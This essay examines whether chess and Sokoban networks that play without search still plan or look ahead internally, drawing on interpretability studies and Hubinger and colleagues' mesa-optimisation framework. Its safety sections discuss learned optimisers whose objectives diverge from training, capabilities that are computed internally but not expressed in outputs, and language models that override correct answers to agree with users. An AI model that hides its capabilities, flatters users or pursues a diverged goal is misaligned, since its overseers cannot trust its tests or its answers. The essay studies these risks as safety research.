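| Average policy loss, final layer | 2.22 | 0.52 |

The search visited the correct move most often in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have pushed T82 towards the solution. In most of the 49 exceptions, the value head wrongly rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search gave that move few visits.

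The training targets are therefore not the problem. Training reduces the average loss over many positions, so a change that makes a few positions worse can survive if it helps enough others. The last layer raises the loss on forgotten puzzles by about 0.5 and lowers it on solved ones by the same amount. Because there are almost three times as many solved puzzles, it reduces the average loss across these hard tactical puzzles from 1.21 to 0.98. It probably helps even more in the ordinary positions that make up most of the training data.

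### Recovering the move with search

The full Leela engine can correct the policy's mistake because it evaluates the position after the sacrifice, and the value head's evaluation of that position is usually accurate. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine with different limits on the number of nodes (positions in the search tree), using the same value head with the policy from either the final layer or layer 13.

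| Nodes | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, final layer | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

A search of eight nodes solves more than half of the forgotten puzzles, and a search of 800 solves nearly all of them. The final layer lowers the probability of the sacrifice, so the search visits it later and needs more nodes to discover its value.

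The top row says nothing about which layer is better, because Sandmann and colleagues sorted the puzzles by whether the final layer got them right. Adding the two sets together gives a fairer comparison. With one node, the final layer finds the right move in 73% of the puzzles and layer 13 in 68%. With eight nodes, layer 13 is ahead by 92% to 88%. (The solved set may leave out puzzles that the final layer solved only narrowly, which would make its totals look too low.)

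On tactical puzzles, the last layer's changes help when the program has to play the policy's first choice, but they can hurt performance when even a little search is available to reject bad sacrifices. A match between the two versions of the engine would show whether this also holds in full games, where the last layer's evaluation of quiet moves matters much more.

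## Whether playing without search means playing without planning or goals

A program that plays without search may still contain a network that plans or pursues a goal. Researchers explain strong searchless play in three ways. Suppose the network correctly rejects the queen's capture in the earlier small tree, where a pawn can recapture the queen.

| Explanation | Why the network rejects queen takes knight |
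|---|---|
| Heuristics | A learned rule lowers the score of any queen move to a square that a pawn attacks |
| Stored planning | Stockfish's search found the recapture in similar positions, and training on its low labels produced a low score here |
| Internal planning | A middle layer represents the pawn taking the queen, and later layers use this to lower the score |

Stored planning, heuristics and internal planning could all help explain the same move. Stored planning explains where the network's judgement came from, while heuristics and internal planning describe what the network computes when it moves. Those two can also operate together, as they seem to in Leela's T82.

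### What the chess evidence supports

These networks clearly rely heavily on heuristics. Leela often finds the first move of a composed problem without evaluating the position as won, and DeepMind's small network is much weaker in Chess960. But this doesn't show that heuristics alone are enough for expert play. To test that, one could disable T82's known look-ahead routes for whole games. If the network stayed about as strong, heuristics would probably be enough. A large drop in strength would be harder to interpret, because the piece-movement heads probably serve simpler functions too.

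Stored planning is the best documented, since both training methods used search. T82 is one step further from the search than the basic training loop suggests, because it learned from search results that an earlier network had helped produce, as Jenner and colleagues explain. "Stored" is a loose term, though, since the training data left out the lines of play, so the network can't simply have memorised plans.

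Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large transformers are more than statistical pattern recognisers and are a powerful technique for "general algorithm approximation". This could mean that the network gives roughly the same answers as Stockfish, or that it goes through similar steps to reach them. The network could give similar answers without following similar steps, just as a printed table of logarithms gives the results of a calculation without performing it.

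DeepMind found that the network evaluates new positions well, which supports the claim about its answers. However, a large set of heuristics could also do this, and Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine the computation inside the network. The network can't be repeating Stockfish's full search, because even in 50 milliseconds Stockfish examines far more positions than 16 layers could work through in sequence.

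### A network that passes a test for planning

Evidence for internal planning is stronger in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, than in chess. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested a recurrent Sokoban network that had learned to play from rewards alone, with no search program to copy and no built-in model of the game. They count a network as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose what to do.

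Researchers trained probes on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, a probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction, using only the 32 numbers that a layer stored for that square. Across the whole board, the predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples. In one, it first planned a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The plans also became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before acting.

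To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network walked the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In a similar test with boxes, it pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% for random changes.

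Jenner's team had no comparable result in chess, where disrupting T82's look-ahead only made the right move less likely.

Taufeeque and colleagues later traced how a similar Sokoban network builds its plans. They found 59 channels (sets of numbers covering the board) that hold the planned paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Some of the network's weights encode how each move changes a position, forming part of a model of the game. When two routes for a box compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

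| | Leela's T82 | Sokoban networks |
|---|---|---|
| Represents future actions | Yes, in selected puzzles | Yes, as routes across the board |
| Evaluates alternatives | Processes two lines, but may not compare them | Drops blocked routes and chooses between competing ones |
| Uses them to choose an action | Disrupting them often spoils the choice | Changing them usually redirects the network |
| Improves with more time to compute | Can't use more time within a pass | Yes |
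| Learned from a search program | Yes | No |

By Bush and colleagues' test, the case that T82 plans is weakest on evaluation. They note that Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead but didn't investigate a wider capacity to plan. Part of the difference may come from the games. A Sokoban plan doesn't have to answer an opponent's best reply, and its route is easy to draw as arrows on a board. A chess plan may be much harder to read from a network's activations. Planning doesn't seem to require recurrence, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without it.

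### Whether the judgement depends on a searching teacher

The chess results show that a network can keep much of the benefit of search without searching during play. Because Stockfish or MCTS supplied the training targets, the results don't show that expert judgement can arise without search in training either.

Maia-3 plays strongly after learning only from human games. The people who played those games calculated variations, so their searching also shaped what Maia-3 learned.

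The Sokoban networks are a better counterexample because they were trained without a teacher that searches. But they seem to have learned their own form of search, so they show that planning can develop without such a teacher, not that a network can do without planning.

A similar test in chess would train a randomly initialized network through self-play in which neither side searches. Miłosz and colleagues' policy-only training isn't such a test, because BT4 had already learned from search. If a network trained without search from the start reached expert strength, the next step would be to test it for internal look-ahead.

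The two kinds of teacher also limit the trained network's strength differently. Ruoss and colleagues write that their method needs a strong oracle, here Stockfish, to label the data, and is unlikely to produce a player much better than that oracle. They see this as a safety advantage because major unknown capabilities are unlikely to emerge quickly. Leela's training loop has no such fixed limit, since a better network also improves the search that produces the next training targets.

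### Winning without remembering a plan

DeepMind's network chooses each move afresh, but its moves can still add up to a win because progress stays on the board. A rook that has reached a good square is still there on the next turn, and the network then chooses the move that looks best from the improved position.

Whether DeepMind's network pursues a goal depends on the definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's behavioural objective, which is what it appears to optimise judging by its actions, from an objective that it uses internally. By the behavioural standard, the network is goal-directed for most of a game, because assuming that it aims to win would predict many of its moves.

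In won positions, the network may switch between winning lines without giving mate, so "reach a position that Stockfish evaluates as winning" describes its apparent objective better than "give checkmate". This doesn't mean that the network developed a goal of its own, because its training labels never favoured the quicker win.

An internal definition is based on how the system produces its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the optimising and the cap itself performs no such search.

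Whether the network is an optimiser under this definition depends on whether it searches within a single pass, not on whether it keeps any memory between moves. Stockfish could erase its memory after every move and still be an optimiser, because it would run a full search on each turn even though no plan carried over from the last one.

The definition also gives an odd result for value maximisation, because the program and the network together arguably count as a very simple optimiser. But people wrote the comparison of moves into the program, so this doesn't show whether the network learned to optimise.

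### Learned optimisation

Hubinger and colleagues discuss networks that become optimisers through training, which they call mesa-optimisers. Such a network might pursue an objective that matches the training objective on familiar inputs but differs elsewhere. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might head for red objects instead.

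They use a simple model to explain when training might favour a network that searches. Suppose training can supply a total of *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of possible behaviours. The network faces *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different behaviour. It can also do *x* bits of optimisation itself at run time, but learning to do so uses up *f*(*x*) of the training total. Training then favours the *x* that maximises

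(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and learning to do 20 bits of run-time optimisation uses 500 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, a network that does no optimisation gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits for each, while one that does gets only 500/10 + 20 = 70. With 100 kinds, the network that optimises gets more, 25 bits for each compared with 10.

Chess has an enormous number of positions, which seems to favour search. Hubinger and colleagues thought a simple network trained to estimate action-values would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. DeepMind's network estimates action-values and plays very well, though it learned them from Stockfish's labels rather than its own games. Because this network resembles T82 in design and strength, Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also look ahead internally, but they tested only T82.

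The prediction could also fail because chess positions have so much in common. In the model, each situation needs a completely different behaviour, but in chess a rule about queens and pawns applies in millions of positions. This makes the effective *N* much smaller than the number of positions, and stored heuristics more useful.

Hubinger and colleagues' other considerations give reasons both to expect and to doubt that Leela's network searches internally. A search procedure could be a compact substitute for a huge number of separate rules, and training tends to favour compact solutions. However, a fixed number of layers leaves little time to search, and T82 can't save intermediate results for the next move. The engine also runs MCTS outside the network, which reduces the need for search inside it. But the policy is trained to predict what MCTS will find, so some internal look-ahead would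 help.

The chess evidence covers only part of the definition of an optimiser. T82 represents future moves and uses them, but nobody has shown that it searches among alternatives for the best one. Nor has anyone identified an objective that the policy uses to compare moves. The value head predicts the result of the game, but the policy head doesn't use its output.

Taufeeque and colleagues make a stronger claim about their Sokoban network, writing that it shows that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They argue that the activations along its paths work somewhat like a learned value function, which differs from the training reward. The network loses 0.1 points of reward for each step, but the activations don't reflect the length of a route. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer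 of two routes.

There is good evidence that this network searches. It is more debatable whether it represents an objective explicitly, because its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the process and isn't stored as a score. So it might not count as an optimizer under a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

### How useful this is for AI safety

In the post about the chess project, lead author Erik Jenner called the results "only mildly useful for AI safety", though his reflections might not represent the whole team's views. Safety researchers have mostly worried about general-purpose search with a compact objective that someone could replace to direct the same search toward another goal. Jenner never expected to find this in Leela. Any search there would probably be specific to chess and mixed with many heuristics, and it might not represent the aim of winning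 anywhere. The team didn't look for a replaceable objective, but Jenner thought one was unlikely to exist.

Jenner also doubted that a vague description of a network's algorithm would be of much direct use. A probe might be an easier way to find a part of the network that matters for safety.

That judgement seems fair for the evidence of look-ahead alone. The forgotten puzzles give a more practical reason for concern, which doesn't depend on the network having a compact objective. If a network can compute a solution and then output something else, tests of its output may underestimate what it can do. Sandmann and colleagues connect this to hidden capabilities in AI systems, which might appear when the inputs change.

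### From chess to language models

Chess suits stored judgement unusually well. Its rules are exact, so a program can list every legal move. The board shows nearly everything that matters, and Stockfish can easily rate billions of moves. A language model asked whether a company should move its factory has no complete list of answers to score. It may also lack facts that would decide the question, and its developers have no engine that can easily rate each answer.

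DeepMind's result is weak evidence that a language model can make expert judgements on open questions in a single pass. It is more relevant to mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, because reliable training signals are much easier to get there.

Jenner and colleagues warn that their evidence of look-ahead doesn't support immediate conclusions about language models either, and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. In the interview with Filan, Jenner added that planning in a language model might look quite different.

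There is some direct evidence of look-ahead in language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could represent possible rhyme words before it began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed one of those words, the model wrote a line with a different but suitable ending, not just a worse line. This is look-ahead in the same broad sense as in T82. But Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompts the researchers studied.

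Other results favour heuristics. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that language models can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. So a correct answer doesn't show that the model used an exact method, even when one exists. Sandmann and colleagues also cite studies in which middle layers contained the correct answer but later layers replaced it, in one case because of false examples in the prompt and in another because of a tendency to agree with the user.

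Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the comparison with searchless chess less direct. Sandmann and colleagues describe this reasoning as a search over possible chains of thought, guided by the model. Developers then reward chains that reach correct, checkable answers, which trains the model to produce similar ones. This resembles Leela's training loop. In this respect, a model that writes out its reasoning is more like the full Leela engine, while one that answers immediately is closer to policy-only play. The similarity is limited because a single chain of thought may not explore any alternatives.

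Written reasoning also doesn't show how much planning takes place inside each forward pass. The Sokoban experiments suggest a test in which researchers replace a future step that the model represents, then check across many prompts whether its next words change to fit the new step.
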